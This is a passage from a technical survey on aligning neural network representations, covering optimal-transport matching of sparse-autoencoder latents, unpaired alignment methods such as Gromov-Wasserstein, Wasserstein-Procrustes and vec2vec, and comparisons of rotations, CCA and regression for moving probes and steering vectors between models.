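With 100 latents, the small leads on GPT-2 could be due to chance, but the leads on Gemma are too large to be. The GPT-2 SAEs describe the residual stream, where a direction can persist from one layer to the next. The Gemma SAEs describe MLP outputs, which each layer computes anew, and this may be why decoder directions did so badly there.

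The judgement is somewhat biased towards the new method, because the descriptions came from the tokens that activate each latent, and the method uses the same information. The methods were almost equal on a more independent test, which replaced each latent with its match and measured how well the SAE still reconstructed the model's activations. For layers 12 and 13 of Gemma, for example, the explained variance was 0.7196 with context matching and 0.7188 with the better decoder method.

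Cao and colleagues also tested the methods on addition, where people can judge the matches by eye. They gave Gemma all 100 sums of two single digits and plotted each latent's activation as a 10-by-10 grid. A latent for "the first number is 5", for example, is active in a single row. Volunteers who didn't know which method had produced which match ranked the context method well above the decoder methods. All the latents came from a single layer, so the test shows that contexts can capture fine distinctions but not whether they can do so across different spaces.

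Their theory also includes a rule for any nearest-neighbour match. If each measured distance may be wrong by up to 0.02, the best candidate has to be more than 0.04 closer than the runner-up for us to be sure it is the nearest. Matches with a smaller gap are better reported as uncertain.

The method has not been tested on separately trained models, but most of it should carry over. Step 3 works because every token has an activation vector at both layers. If two models process the same texts with the same tokenization, we can record the first model's vectors at the tokens that activate a latent in the second, so no rotation is necessary. However, the similarity between contexts now depends on the first model's vectors. If that model represents two dialects of Spanish almost identically, a latent in the second model that responds to only one of them will look much like a latent that responds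 to both. Repeating the comparison with vectors from the second model or a third one would reveal such cases.

Because the context method can match latents that fire on different tokens, it can also produce false matches. A latent for "Monday" and one for "Tuesday" never fire on the same token, so their co-activation is 0, but their contexts may be similar. Co-activation is the stricter test and takes far less compute, because the context method solves a separate transport problem for every pair of latents. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each would require about a billion such problems, so a practical version would first shortlist pairs using co-activation or average context vectors.

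## Aligning networks without matched inputs

The methods so far need both networks' responses to the same inputs, which are sometimes unavailable. We may have a million pictures for a vision model and a million sentences for a language model, but no captions linking them. We may have a database of text embeddings (vectors that summarise whole passages) without the texts or the model that produced them. Two people may have looked at different photographs while their brains were scanned. In each case, no row of one activation matrix has a known match in the other, so we can't compute XᵀY or correlate units across the two matrices.

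Without matched inputs, an alignment method can use only the arrangement of points within each space. If two networks differ by a rotation, two inputs that are close together in one are equally close in the other, so the pattern of distances can be used to infer which inputs correspond. Optimal transport, which the previous section used mainly to pair units, here pairs inputs, and a rotation is then computed from those pairs.

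### Comparing distances: Gromov-Wasserstein matching

Ordinary transport needs a cost for pairing input i in one network with input j in the other. The distance between their activation vectors is meaningless if the two spaces have unrelated axes. Gromov-Wasserstein matching compares distances within each space instead. Let D<sub>ik</sub> be the distance between inputs i and k in the first network, and D′<sub>jl</sub> the distance between inputs j and l in the second. The method looks for the transport plan P that minimises

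$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(D_{ik}-D'_{jl}\big)^2\,P_{ij}P_{kl}.$$

Pairing i with j and k with l adds only a small penalty if i and k are about as far apart as j and l. The networks can have different widths, because the formula contains no coordinates.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, solved the problem as a series of ordinary transport problems:

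1. Calculate the table of distances within each space.
2. Choose a starting plan, such as one that spreads every input's mass evenly.
3. For each possible pair (i, j), add up the mismatches between i's distances and j's distances, weighted by the current plan.
4. Use these sums as costs and find a new plan by Sinkhorn iteration.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the plan stops changing.

The computation grows with the cube of the number of inputs, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola matched at most 20,000 words per language. They then used the transport plan to fit one Procrustes rotation, which they applied to the rest of the vocabulary.

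On word embeddings from different languages, the method found the right Spanish translation of an English word 81.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% for a rotation fitted to 5,000 known word pairs. It did worse on distant languages, scoring 43.7% from Russian to English, against 58.2% for the fitted rotation. On a harder data set, rescaling both similarity tables to the same range raised accuracy from English to Finnish from 6.8% to 18.3%.

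### Matching and rotating in turn: Wasserstein-Procrustes

Wasserstein-Procrustes looks for the pairing and the rotation together:

$$\min_{Q,\,P}\ \|XQ-PY\|^2 ,$$

where Q is orthogonal and P reorders the rows of Y. Each half is easy if we know the other, so the basic method alternates between them:

1. Choose a starting rotation Q.
2. Rotate X by Q and find the cheapest pairing between its points and those of Y.
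3. Treat that pairing as correct and refit Q by orthogonal Procrustes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the pairing stops changing.

*Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes* (Grave, Joulin and Berthet, 2018) handles large data sets by pairing only a small random batch at each step and adjusting the rotation Q slightly instead of refitting it.

Wasserstein-Procrustes and Gromov-Wasserstein matching are closely related. With the best rotation for each pairing, Wasserstein-Procrustes amounts to finding the pairing P that maximises the sum of the singular values of XᵀPY. Alvarez-Melis, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Optimal Transport with Global Invariances*, show that Gromov-Wasserstein matching, with cosine similarities in place of distances, maximises the sum of their squares. It therefore depends even more on the directions of greatest variance.

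### How the search goes wrong

Sometimes the distances between inputs aren't enough to determine the correct pairing. Suppose we receive the four-input matrix X and a copy of it with the rows in an unknown order. Inputs 1 and 2 are 4 apart, inputs 3 and 4 are 2 apart, and all other pairs are 2.24 apart. These distances distinguish inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4, but exchanging 1 with 2, or 3 with 4, changes none of them. Four of the 24 possible pairings therefore fit perfectly, though only one is correct. Real data are rarely so symmetric, but nearly symmetric data cause the same problem when noise is larger than the small differences in distance that would identify the correct pairing.

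Unequal stretching can make a wrong pairing fit better than the right one. In the tripled copy of X, inputs 3 and 4 are 6 apart, while inputs 1 and 2 are still 4 apart. Pairing every input with itself gives a total squared mismatch of 23.5, counting each pair of inputs once. Pairing inputs 1 and 2 with inputs 3 and 4 instead reduces it to 15.5.

The search can also get stuck when a unique best answer exists. Suppose Y equals X and Wasserstein-Procrustes starts from a rotation of 90 degrees. Input 1 moves from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and the nearest point of Y is input 3, at (0, 1). The pairing with the smallest total squared distance matches inputs 1 and 2 with inputs 3 and 4, and the best rotation for that pairing is again 90 degrees. The method stops at a squared distance of 4, although the right answer has a distance of 0. Gromov-Wasserstein matching can get stuck in a similar way, and its one-to-one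 version is the quadratic assignment problem, which is NP-hard.

A better starting point helps avoid such false minima. Grave and colleagues first solve an easier problem in which each word can partially match several others, and find the partial matching that makes the two similarity tables agree most closely. This problem is convex, so it has no false minima, and its solution provides a starting rotation. They tested the method on pairs of word embeddings that differed in one aspect of training. The table shows accuracy on words ranked 5,000 to 10,000.

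| Difference between the two runs | Random start | Convex start |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 70% | 100% |
| Training data | 62% | 100% |
| Size of the context window | 39% | 98.7% |
| Training algorithm | 59% | 98.5% |

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues instead begin with a strong entropy penalty, which keeps the early pairings vague, and weaken it by 5% at each step.

Known pairs can break a true symmetry, which neither remedy can do. In the four-input example, knowing the partner of input 1 also determines the partner of input 2, and knowing the partner of input 3 determines the rest. In D dimensions, D noise-free pairs that point in independent directions determine the rotation. Fewer pairs can still provide a starting rotation from which the alternation reaches the right answer.

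### Text embeddings without their texts

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates embeddings between models without any paired examples. They trained it on a million texts per model, with no overlap. The translator is a neural network with several training goals: a second network should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones, translating there and back should return the original, and similarities between texts should be preserved. In an ablation on one pair of models, dropping either of the last two goals reduced accuracy to zero.

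Jha and colleagues tested whether vec2vec could find a text's embedding in the second model among 8,192 candidates. It succeeded 82–100% of the time across 20 ordered pairs of five text models. They also tried several transport methods, including Gromov-Wasserstein matching, and gave these an advantage by using the same texts in both sets, in an unknown order. Even the best of these methods found almost no correct matches between models with different underlying architectures. The correct text's average rank was between 2,664 and 3,888, compared with 4,096 by chance.

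Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, then replaced the neural translator with a nearly orthogonal linear map. The procedure combines the two approaches above, but compares distances between groups of texts rather than single texts:

1. Sort each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, and pair the clusters by comparing the two tables of similarities between their centres.
2. Repeat this 30 times, and describe every text by its similarities to all the paired centres.
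3. Match each text to the average of its 50 nearest neighbours in the other model, and fit a Procrustes rotation.
4. Rotate, match and refit 50 to 100 times, then make one final correction using clusters.

Dar used 60,000 texts, held out 8,192 of them for testing, and divided the rest between the two models without overlap.

| Models | No translation | Best transport method | vec2vec | Dar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
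| GTE to Stella, both built on BERT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Granite to GTR | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GTR to GTE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The first row is poor evidence of convergence between networks, and the other rows are much more informative. Three of the five models in the first row build on BERT, and their embeddings match almost perfectly with no translation, presumably because the models started from the same pretrained weights. Dar's method also uses only the geometry of the embeddings, so the transport methods probably had enough information but could not find the right pairing. Cluster centres average out the peculiarities of single texts, and 20 points are far easier to match than 8,192. Dar suspects that Gromov-Wasserstein matching would also work with 20 points.

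Dar's method takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics card. Dar's method is also more stable. With unrelated models, only 3 of 15 vec2vec runs reached 80% accuracy within a fixed training budget, and Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs. Dar's method had trouble only with GTR and GTE, where using 20 clusters often led to a worse solution. Using 30 clusters made this rarer, and the runs that still failed had about 90% accuracy.

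When Jha and colleagues applied their translators to medical records, which were unlike their training data, accuracy between different architectures fell to 1–60%. Translation to or from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, succeeded 0–72% of the time. Dar repeated only the main experiment, so the linear method may have the same weakness.

High retrieval accuracy also overstates how closely the spaces match. After Dar's alignment, the average cosine similarity between a translated embedding and its true counterpart was only 0.49 to 0.71, with the mean removed. That is enough to pick one text out of 8,192, but a probe or a sparse autoencoder needs a closer match. The experiments also used finished text embeddings rather than the internal layers of language models.

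### Brain recordings from different pictures

Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, applied Dar's procedure to brain scans of eight people who had each seen up to 10,000 photographs. For fitting, they used only photographs that no other participant had seen. They first trained a separate encoder on each person's scans, which reduced each response to 128 numbers and was trained to give similar outputs whenever that person saw the same photograph again. They then fitted strict rotations between people and tested them on 515 photographs that all eight had seen.

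Different random starts led to different rotations, some poor. The researchers therefore fitted ten candidates for each ordered pair of people and chose the most cycle-consistent combination. This needs no matched inputs, but it needs at least three people. It can also miss errors that are consistent with each other. If the maps from A to B and from A to C both exchange the same two inputs, and the map from B to C is correct, the three maps agree perfectly even though two are wrong.

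Finally, they replaced the 56 chosen rotations with eight, one from each person into a shared space.

| Method | Average rank of the right photograph | Right photograph first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 258 | 0.2% |
| Gromov-Wasserstein on PCA-reduced scans | 166 | 1.1% |
| Gromov-Wasserstein on the encoders' outputs | 81 | 46.5% |
| Rotations without matched photographs | 2.70 | 78% |
| The same, through a shared space | 2.11 | 82% |
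| Procrustes with up to 485 matched photographs | 1.68 | 88.2% |

The Gromov-Wasserstein baseline used entropy regularisation and worked directly on the 515 test photographs in an unknown order. Every point therefore had a true partner, but the method had far fewer points than the rotations did, so the comparison reflects the number of points as well as the algorithms. An average rank of 81 alongside 46.5% correct matches might mean that the method aligned some pairs of people well and settled on a wrong solution for others.

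Replacing PCA with the encoders raised the baseline's accuracy from 1.1% to 46.5%, so accuracy depends heavily on the choice of representation. The shared geometry may therefore come partly from the encoders, which all had the same design and training objective, and not only from the brain responses. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the two contributions.

### A few pairs and much unpaired data

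Researchers often have some matched inputs, but not enough. SOTAlign (Roschmann and colleagues) combines a small set of image–caption pairs with a much larger unpaired collection. It first fits a rough linear map to the pairs, usually by CCA. This map gives a similarity between any image and any text, which is used to compute a transport plan for each batch of unpaired data. SOTAlign then trains new maps to match the known pairs while keeping their transport plans on unpaired batches close to those of the rough map.

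The main experiment used 10,000 image-text pairs, plus up to a million unpaired images and a million unpaired texts. The comparison method learns only from pairs. The first two columns show how often the top result was correct on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and the third shows accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs.

| Training data and method | Image from caption | Caption from image | ImageNet |
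|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pairs, comparison method | 21.0% | 27.4% | 35.6% |
| 10,000 pairs and unpaired data, SOTAlign | 26.5% | 34.1% | 46.1% |
| 1 million pairs, comparison method | 35.5% | 45.5% | 56.4% |

SOTAlign needed about a quarter as many pairs as the comparison method to reach the same accuracy. In the earlier speech experiment, adding 100,000 unpaired recordings and texts raised accuracy from 72.4% with CCA to 78.4%.

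Much of the gain depends on using transport. When Roschmann and colleagues kept CCA as the rough map but used CKA to keep the whole similarity table close to the rough map's table, average COCO accuracy was 23.5%, compared with 30.3% with transport plans. A likely reason is that the rough map identifies which items belong together more reliably than it measures exactly how similar they are.

SOTAlign and the comparison method both failed with only 100 pairs. After centring, 100 pairs span at most 99 directions in each model, so the rough map has no information about the other directions. SOTAlign also needs unpaired data that resemble the paired data. Its accuracy fell as the two became less alike, and was close to the comparison method's when random vectors replaced the unpaired data.

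Some models are also easier to align than others. Before training, Roschmann and colleagues measured how much an image's nearest neighbours overlapped with those of its caption. Across pairs of vision and language models, this overlap correlated at 0.95 with SOTAlign's later accuracy, so measuring it on the available image-caption pairs is a quick way to choose which models to align.

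## Choosing between rotation, correlation and transport

With matched inputs, a researcher can fit a rotation, run CCA or match individual units on the same two activation matrices. The three methods can disagree about how similar the networks are, because each is unaffected by different changes to the activations.

### The methods side by side

In the table below, N is the number of inputs and D is the number of units in each network. The scores are for the three altered copies of the four-input matrix X.

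| | Orthogonal Procrustes | CCA | Soft matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves | distances and angles between inputs | what a linear readout can recover | each unit's pattern of responses |
| Ignores | rotations and reflections | any invertible linear map | the order and scale of units |
| Returns | a map between whole spaces | a shared subspace with its own axes | weighted pairs of individual units |
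| Score, units swapped | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score, space rotated by 45° | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Score, second unit tripled | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Inputs needed | more than D, covering every direction of interest | about 100 per unit, to keep chance correlations low | enough for every unit to be active many times |
| Computing cost | ND², plus a multiple of D³ | the same, plus whitening | ND² for the table, then about D³ log D |
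| Unequal widths | needs zero-padding or PCA | no extra step | no extra step |
| Randomly wrong pairs | tolerable with enough data | riskier, because whitening magnifies noise | tolerable with enough data |
| Typical failure | a few large directions give a good score while rare features end up misaligned | noise gives near-perfect correlations | units with no counterpart still get a partner |

The three methods can score the same pair of networks differently, so running all three helps to show how the networks differ. A high CCA score with a lower Procrustes score suggests that the networks stretch shared directions by different amounts. If the Procrustes score is high and the soft matching score is low, the networks probably have the same geometry on different axes.

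Random pairing errors do less damage than systematic ones. On centred data, shuffling a share p of the rows of Y shrinks XᵀY by a factor of 1 − p on average, because the shuffled rows contribute nothing to it on average. The singular vectors of XᵀY stay the same, and so do the best rotation, the canonical directions and the best pairing of units, though the correlations fall. In a finite sample, the shuffled rows also add noise, which puts CCA at more risk. Systematic errors, such as a one-token shift between two texts, can change the fitted map.

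*Two Stages of Folding* (2026) fits linear maps between protein-folding models after shuffling the pairs so that every pair is wrong. On test data, ridge regression and CCA had slightly positive explained variance, while a rotation of whitened activations scored about −1. A score of −1 is expected when predictions have the same variance as the target but are unrelated to it. The squared error is then the sum of the two variances, which is twice the target's variance, so the explained variance is 1 − 2 = −1. Regression avoids this by shrinking its predictions towards the mean. Wrong pairs are therefore easier to notice with a rotation, although rotations are no more robust to them.

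### Rotations against free linear maps

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) compared linear regression, Procrustes and one-to-one or soft matching on the same vision networks. They trained pairs of ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 from different seeds, on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet. For each convolutional layer, they recorded every filter's response at the centre of the image. They fitted the maps on four fifths of the images and correlated the mapped responses with the real ones on the remaining fifth.

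Linear regression scored highest at every layer, slightly ahead of Procrustes, and one-to-one matching came third. The same was true of image networks trained without labels, vision transformers and Pythia-160M language models. Alignment weakened with depth in the vision networks but stayed high throughout Pythia.

When Kapoor and colleagues used brain scans to align the visual areas of four people, however, regression clearly outperformed Procrustes, and soft matching came close to Procrustes. So although rotations performed nearly as well as linear maps on these trained networks, they may not on other systems.

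Scoring by correlation may also make rotations look better than they are. A correlation calculated separately for each unit ignores that unit's scale, so Procrustes would score a perfect 1 on the tripled copy of X even though the distances between points would be wrong. A small gap in correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that a rotation reproduces the size of the activations, which matters when moving an SAE with fixed thresholds.

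Most of the Procrustes alignment appeared within the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy peaked. Kapoor and colleagues infer that shared input statistics and architecture drive convergence more than the solution to the task does. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that hard tasks leave few solutions, and proves that minimal networks solving them are linearly related if they use ReLU or a smooth version of it. The early alignment is only moderate evidence against this theory, because one pass through ImageNet covers over a million images and teaches a network much of the task. But the theorem covers linear maps in general, so it doesn't explain why rotations do almost as well.

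Kapoor and colleagues also tested the ImageNet networks on 17 kinds of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The early layers aligned about as well as they did on ordinary photographs, but the deeper layers diverged. Fitting a map on one kind of input and using it on another is therefore risky, especially in deep layers.

### Testing whether networks share their axes

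Two networks can have a high one-to-one score without sharing axes. If one direction dominates a layer's variance, nearly every unit will correlate with it, and units will match well in almost any coordinate system. Kapoor and colleagues controlled for this by randomly rotating one network's activations and matching the units again. The rotation preserves all distances and angles, so any drop in the score must come from losing the original axes.

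The table gives the lowest and highest values across layers.

| Network and data | Score on original axes | Score after rotation | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 0.247 to 0.752 | 0.215 to 0.689 | 6.40% to 51.26% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 0.254 to 0.828 | 0.242 to 0.828 | −3.38% to 35.29% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 0.277 to 0.769 | 0.239 to 0.661 | 5.66% to 63.97% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 0.273 to 0.758 | 0.231 to 0.684 | 2.15% to 35.36% |
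| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.202 to 0.721 | 0.154 to 0.581 | 10.47% to 201.84% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.225 to 0.791 | 0.143 to 0.739 | 2.61% to 180.75% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.288 to 0.746 | 0.181 to 0.599 | 21.72% to 81.12% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 0.292 to 0.799 | 0.171 to 0.562 | 41.95% to 89.68% |

Kapoor and colleagues describe these percentages as drops, but a positive score cannot drop by 202% and stay positive. The figures make sense if the difference is divided by the score after rotation. A layer that falls from 0.60 to 0.20 would then have a difference of 200%, although it has lost only two thirds of its score. The largest value in the table, 201.84%, would be a loss of 67%. The extremes in each column can come from different layers, so the percentages can't be calculated from the other columns. The negative value means that rotation slightly improved the match in at least one layer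 of ResNet50.

These convolutional networks therefore share some of their axes across seeds, as Khosla and Williams had found in ResNet20. The result did not extend to vision transformers, whose scores hardly changed after rotation at any layer. In the transformers, Kapoor and colleagues recorded the class token's vector, which collects information about the whole image. This vector is part of the residual stream, so the test does not cover the hidden neurons of the MLP layers.

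Language models fall in between. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* applies the rotation test to residual streams, using 627 sentences to compare Pythia-160M with each of the other models. It matches each coordinate in one model to the most correlated coordinate in the other. On held-out sentences, the average correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, at 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), but the original axes gave the higher correlation for all 12 pairs. A smaller test could easily miss an effect of this size, so the vision transformers may have weakly shared axes too.

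The original axes matched human brain responses and linguistic features better than randomly rotated axes did, but the best rotation matched them better still for every model and target. In convolutional networks, by contrast, the original axes are much closer to the best rotation.

The shared axes also appear later in training than the shared geometry. Kapoor and colleagues found that Procrustes alignment between Pythia models peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens. The advantage of the original axes was close to zero before training and grew most after about 60 billion tokens. This timing fits the suggestion that the Adam optimiser gradually aligns features with the axes, though neither study tested other optimisers.

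### Telling model families apart

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* uses another criterion, which is whether a measure gives higher scores to models of the same family than to models of different families. It compares 35 vision models pretrained on ImageNet and defines a family by its architecture and training method. Separation is measured by

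$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}},$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the similarity scores within and between families.

| Measure | Separation d′ |
|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
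| Projection-weighted CCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Among the methods that fit a map between units, the stricter ones separated families better. Strictness does not explain the whole order, however, since linear CKA ignores rotations just as Procrustes does. The two scores use the same singular values of XᵀY, but CKA squares them:

$$\text{Procrustes}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i}{\|X\|\,\|Y\|},\qquad \text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|}.$$

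CKA therefore gives more weight to the dominant directions. Its value for the tripled copy of X is 0.62, compared with 0.87 for Procrustes. CKA's greater sensitivity to stretching may help it distinguish families.

The study then combined the measures by similarity network fusion. This method turns each measure's scores into a network of links between models, then repeatedly updates each network using the average of the others, which strengthens links that several measures share. The fused scores had a d′ of 12.42, about three times that of the best single measure, while a plain average of the measures produced no similar gain. In the fused network, ResNets trained without labels grouped with transformers trained without labels rather than with ordinary ResNets.

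Some of this gain may come from fusion strengthening links between near neighbours and weakening the rest, which tends to sharpen any grouping. A plain average does not do this, so a better control would be to sharpen a single measure in the same way. Fusion also gives only a score for each pair of models, with no map between them.

A measure with a high d′ is good at detecting differences between families. Someone looking for features that all families share may prefer a measure with a low d′, since a low value could mean that the families hold much the same information in a linearly readable form.

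### Moving a probe or steering vector

A rotation is a sensible first choice for moving a probe or steering vector between networks, because the same matrix works for both and cannot amplify noise.

McCann had only predicted that rotated steering vectors would work. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested this on language models from five families. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models on the directions for 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 others. They then steered the second model with each transferred direction and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. The table shows how strongly these changes correlated with those caused by the second model's own direction.

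| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Whitening, rotation and rescaling | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The rotation scored 92% as high as ridge regression, and rescaling the axes closed nearly all of the remaining gap. When the words were shuffled, the correlation was zero or slightly negative.

Murphy and Brostow partly explain why rotations do so well. Each block of a transformer reads the residual stream through a normalisation step, which divides each vector by its length. A later layer can compensate for a rotation or a uniform change of scale, but not for unequal stretching, which changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors. The angles between directions are therefore a real property of each model. This doesn't explain why two models should have similar angles. When they replaced the normalisation step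 in a small vision transformer, rotations did no worse relative to ridge regression.

*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) also finds that Procrustes was the best way to translate steering vectors at every layer tested, while linear regression was weaker and less consistent. On average, vectors translated with Procrustes were 5.6 points behind vectors computed in the target model.

Ridge regression is the main alternative to rotation, and it can be better if the networks scale shared directions differently. Murphy and Brostow moved directions from four language models, three of them text-only, into the image-processing part of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B to change which object it reported seeing. At one fixed strength, ridge regression succeeded 85% of the time and rotation 72%. With the strength tuned separately for each map, rotation succeeded 87% of the time and ridge regression 84%, so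 a comparison at a single strength can favour the wrong map.

When the map between models is fitted by regression, probes and steering vectors need different maps. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) move a steering vector from model A to model B with the map fitted from A to B. For a probe, they use the transpose of the map fitted from B to A. Applying A's probe to an activation in B requires first mapping the activation into A's space, and multiplying the probe by the transpose combines both steps in one vector. The two fitted maps are not inverses, so using the wrong one can spoil the transfer.

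A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the map's constant offset should cancel when the vector is mapped between models. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) steers large models with vectors from smaller ones, but it adds the offset to the transferred vector. If the offset is large, it could contribute much of the steering effect.

Sadeghi and Becker compared three language models using ridge regression maps fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81–91% of the target probe's above-chance performance, while steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect. The probe scores were close to their ceiling, which makes losses look smaller. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts worse than neutral text, with an explained variance of 0.13–0.47 compared with 0.48–0.70. It is therefore better to fit the map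 on texts similar to those the probe or steering vector will be used on.

A good probe may steer badly. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, when both disrupted unrelated text equally. Transferring such a probe accurately to another network will not make it a good steering vector.

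Some transfers fail for particular kinds of text. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes moved from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m worked reasonably well on most data sets but not on programming code or on identifying languages. Retraining the probe on the same features restored its performance, so the features had transferred but the probe's original weights no longer suited them.

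Neither kind of map helps much if the models correspond only weakly. When Murphy and Brostow moved word directions into image classifiers trained without text, the rotated vectors had 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors, and ridge regression raised this only to 27%.

### Retrieving matching items

CCA is a good choice for retrieval when there are plenty of correct pairs. It maps both networks into a shared space and can leave out directions that only one of them has. This is probably why GCCA retrieved more translations and tissue patches than GPA in the experiments with several networks.

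With fewer pairs, a rotation may do better. It can also retrieve more matches than an unrestricted linear map with lower squared error, as it did for the language models each trained on a single language. Regression can lower squared error by shrinking its predictions. Suppose one direction in the target correlates at 0.5 with its best predictor, and both have variance 1. Regression halves the predictor and gets a squared error of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, while a rotation keeps its full length and gets 2(1 − 0.5) = 1.

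The smaller error does not necessarily make the right item easier to find. The squared distance from a prediction ŷ to a candidate y<sub>j</sub> is

$$\|\hat y-y_j\|^2=\|\hat y\|^2-2\,\hat y\cdot y_j+\|y_j\|^2 .$$

The first term is the same for every candidate. If regression shrinks ŷ, the middle term shrinks too, and the candidate's own length matters more. Candidates close to the mean then become the nearest neighbours of many unrelated inputs. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length, but it doesn't correct uneven shrinking, which weakens the directions that are hardest to predict. Some of those directions may distinguish two similar sentences.

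*Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* recommends ridge regression to protect against overfitting when training samples are limited. The ridge penalty reduces noise but also shrinks predictions further, so it should be chosen by retrieval accuracy on held-out pairs rather than by squared error. The choice between CCA and a rotation may hardly matter, as in the image–caption experiment, where their scores were almost equal.

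### Finding the same feature in two networks

To find out whether two networks have the same feature, it makes sense to match individual units. As Shah and Khosla point out, optimal transport pairs neurons explicitly, which RSA and CKA cannot do. The rotation tests support matching the channels of convolutional networks directly. There is a theoretical case for matching the hidden neurons of transformers directly too, but no comparable test.

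The main objection to matching individual units is that a shared feature need not lie along a single unit in either network. In residual streams, the axes aligned far better after the best rotation than in the original coordinates, so matching the original coordinates would miss most of what the models share. One remedy is to match sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents instead.

Another is to look for better axes in each network before matching. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* does this with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose activations are as statistically independent as possible. It then pairs the resulting directions one to one and compares the error with two others:

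$$\text{ICA efficiency}=\frac{E_{\text{original axes}}-E_{\text{ICA axes}}}{E_{\text{original axes}}-E_{\text{rotation}}} .$$

An efficiency of 0 means ICA was no better than matching the original units, and 1 means it was as good as a fitted rotation. If the error were 0.10 on the original axes, 0.04 on the ICA axes and 0.02 for the rotation, the efficiency would be 0.75. ICA finds each network's axes separately, so a good match cannot come from rotating one network to fit the other. ICA can fail if the features tend to occur together, because they are then not independent.

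### Measuring overall similarity

Procrustes is a good default for a single similarity score, because it has an exact solution and cannot stretch the data to hide differences in scale. A more flexible map can make two networks look more alike than they are. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) demonstrates this on artificial 64-dimensional data with a known correlation. Each map was fitted on 50,000 points and tested on others. At a true correlation of 0.5, Procrustes gave 0.496. Adding a separate scale factor for each dimension raised the score to 0.553, and an unrestricted linear map gave 0.588.

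One way this can happen is that regression gives more weight to the directions it predicts well. If two directions have correlations of 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5. Weighting each direction by its own correlation gives a cosine similarity of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9^2+0.1^2}{2}}\approx 0.64 .$$

The experiment does not show that Procrustes is better than CCA, because its data were whitened, and on whitened data the Procrustes score is the mean canonical correlation. The experiment also had almost 800 points per dimension, so noise was not a problem. On ordinary activations, the two scores differ because Procrustes gives more weight to high-variance directions.

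That weighting is also the main reason not to rely on Procrustes alone. A few directions with very large activations can determine the score, and superposition can lower it even when two networks have the same features. RSA, linear CKA and soft matching all sorted models into families better than Procrustes did. Reporting linear CKA as well takes almost no extra computation, because it uses the same matrix XᵀY.

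## Matching sparse-autoencoder features across training runs and models

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are easiest to compare when both are trained on the same layer of the same network, because researchers can then compare their decoder directions as they are. To match latents from different networks, researchers must either compare the latents' activations on the same inputs or first fit a map between the networks' activation spaces, such as a Procrustes rotation.

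Comparisons within one network also provide a baseline for comparisons between networks, because they show how much the latents differ when only the SAE's seed changes.

### How many latents recur with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed and saw the same data in the same order. They mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest latent activations on each input and set the rest to zero. In the main experiment, each SAE had 32,768 latents and learned from the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M over 8 billion tokens. The matching rule was strict:

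1. Pair the latents one to one so that the total cosine similarity between encoder directions is as high as possible.
2. Do the same separately for decoder directions.
3. Count a latent as shared only if it has the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

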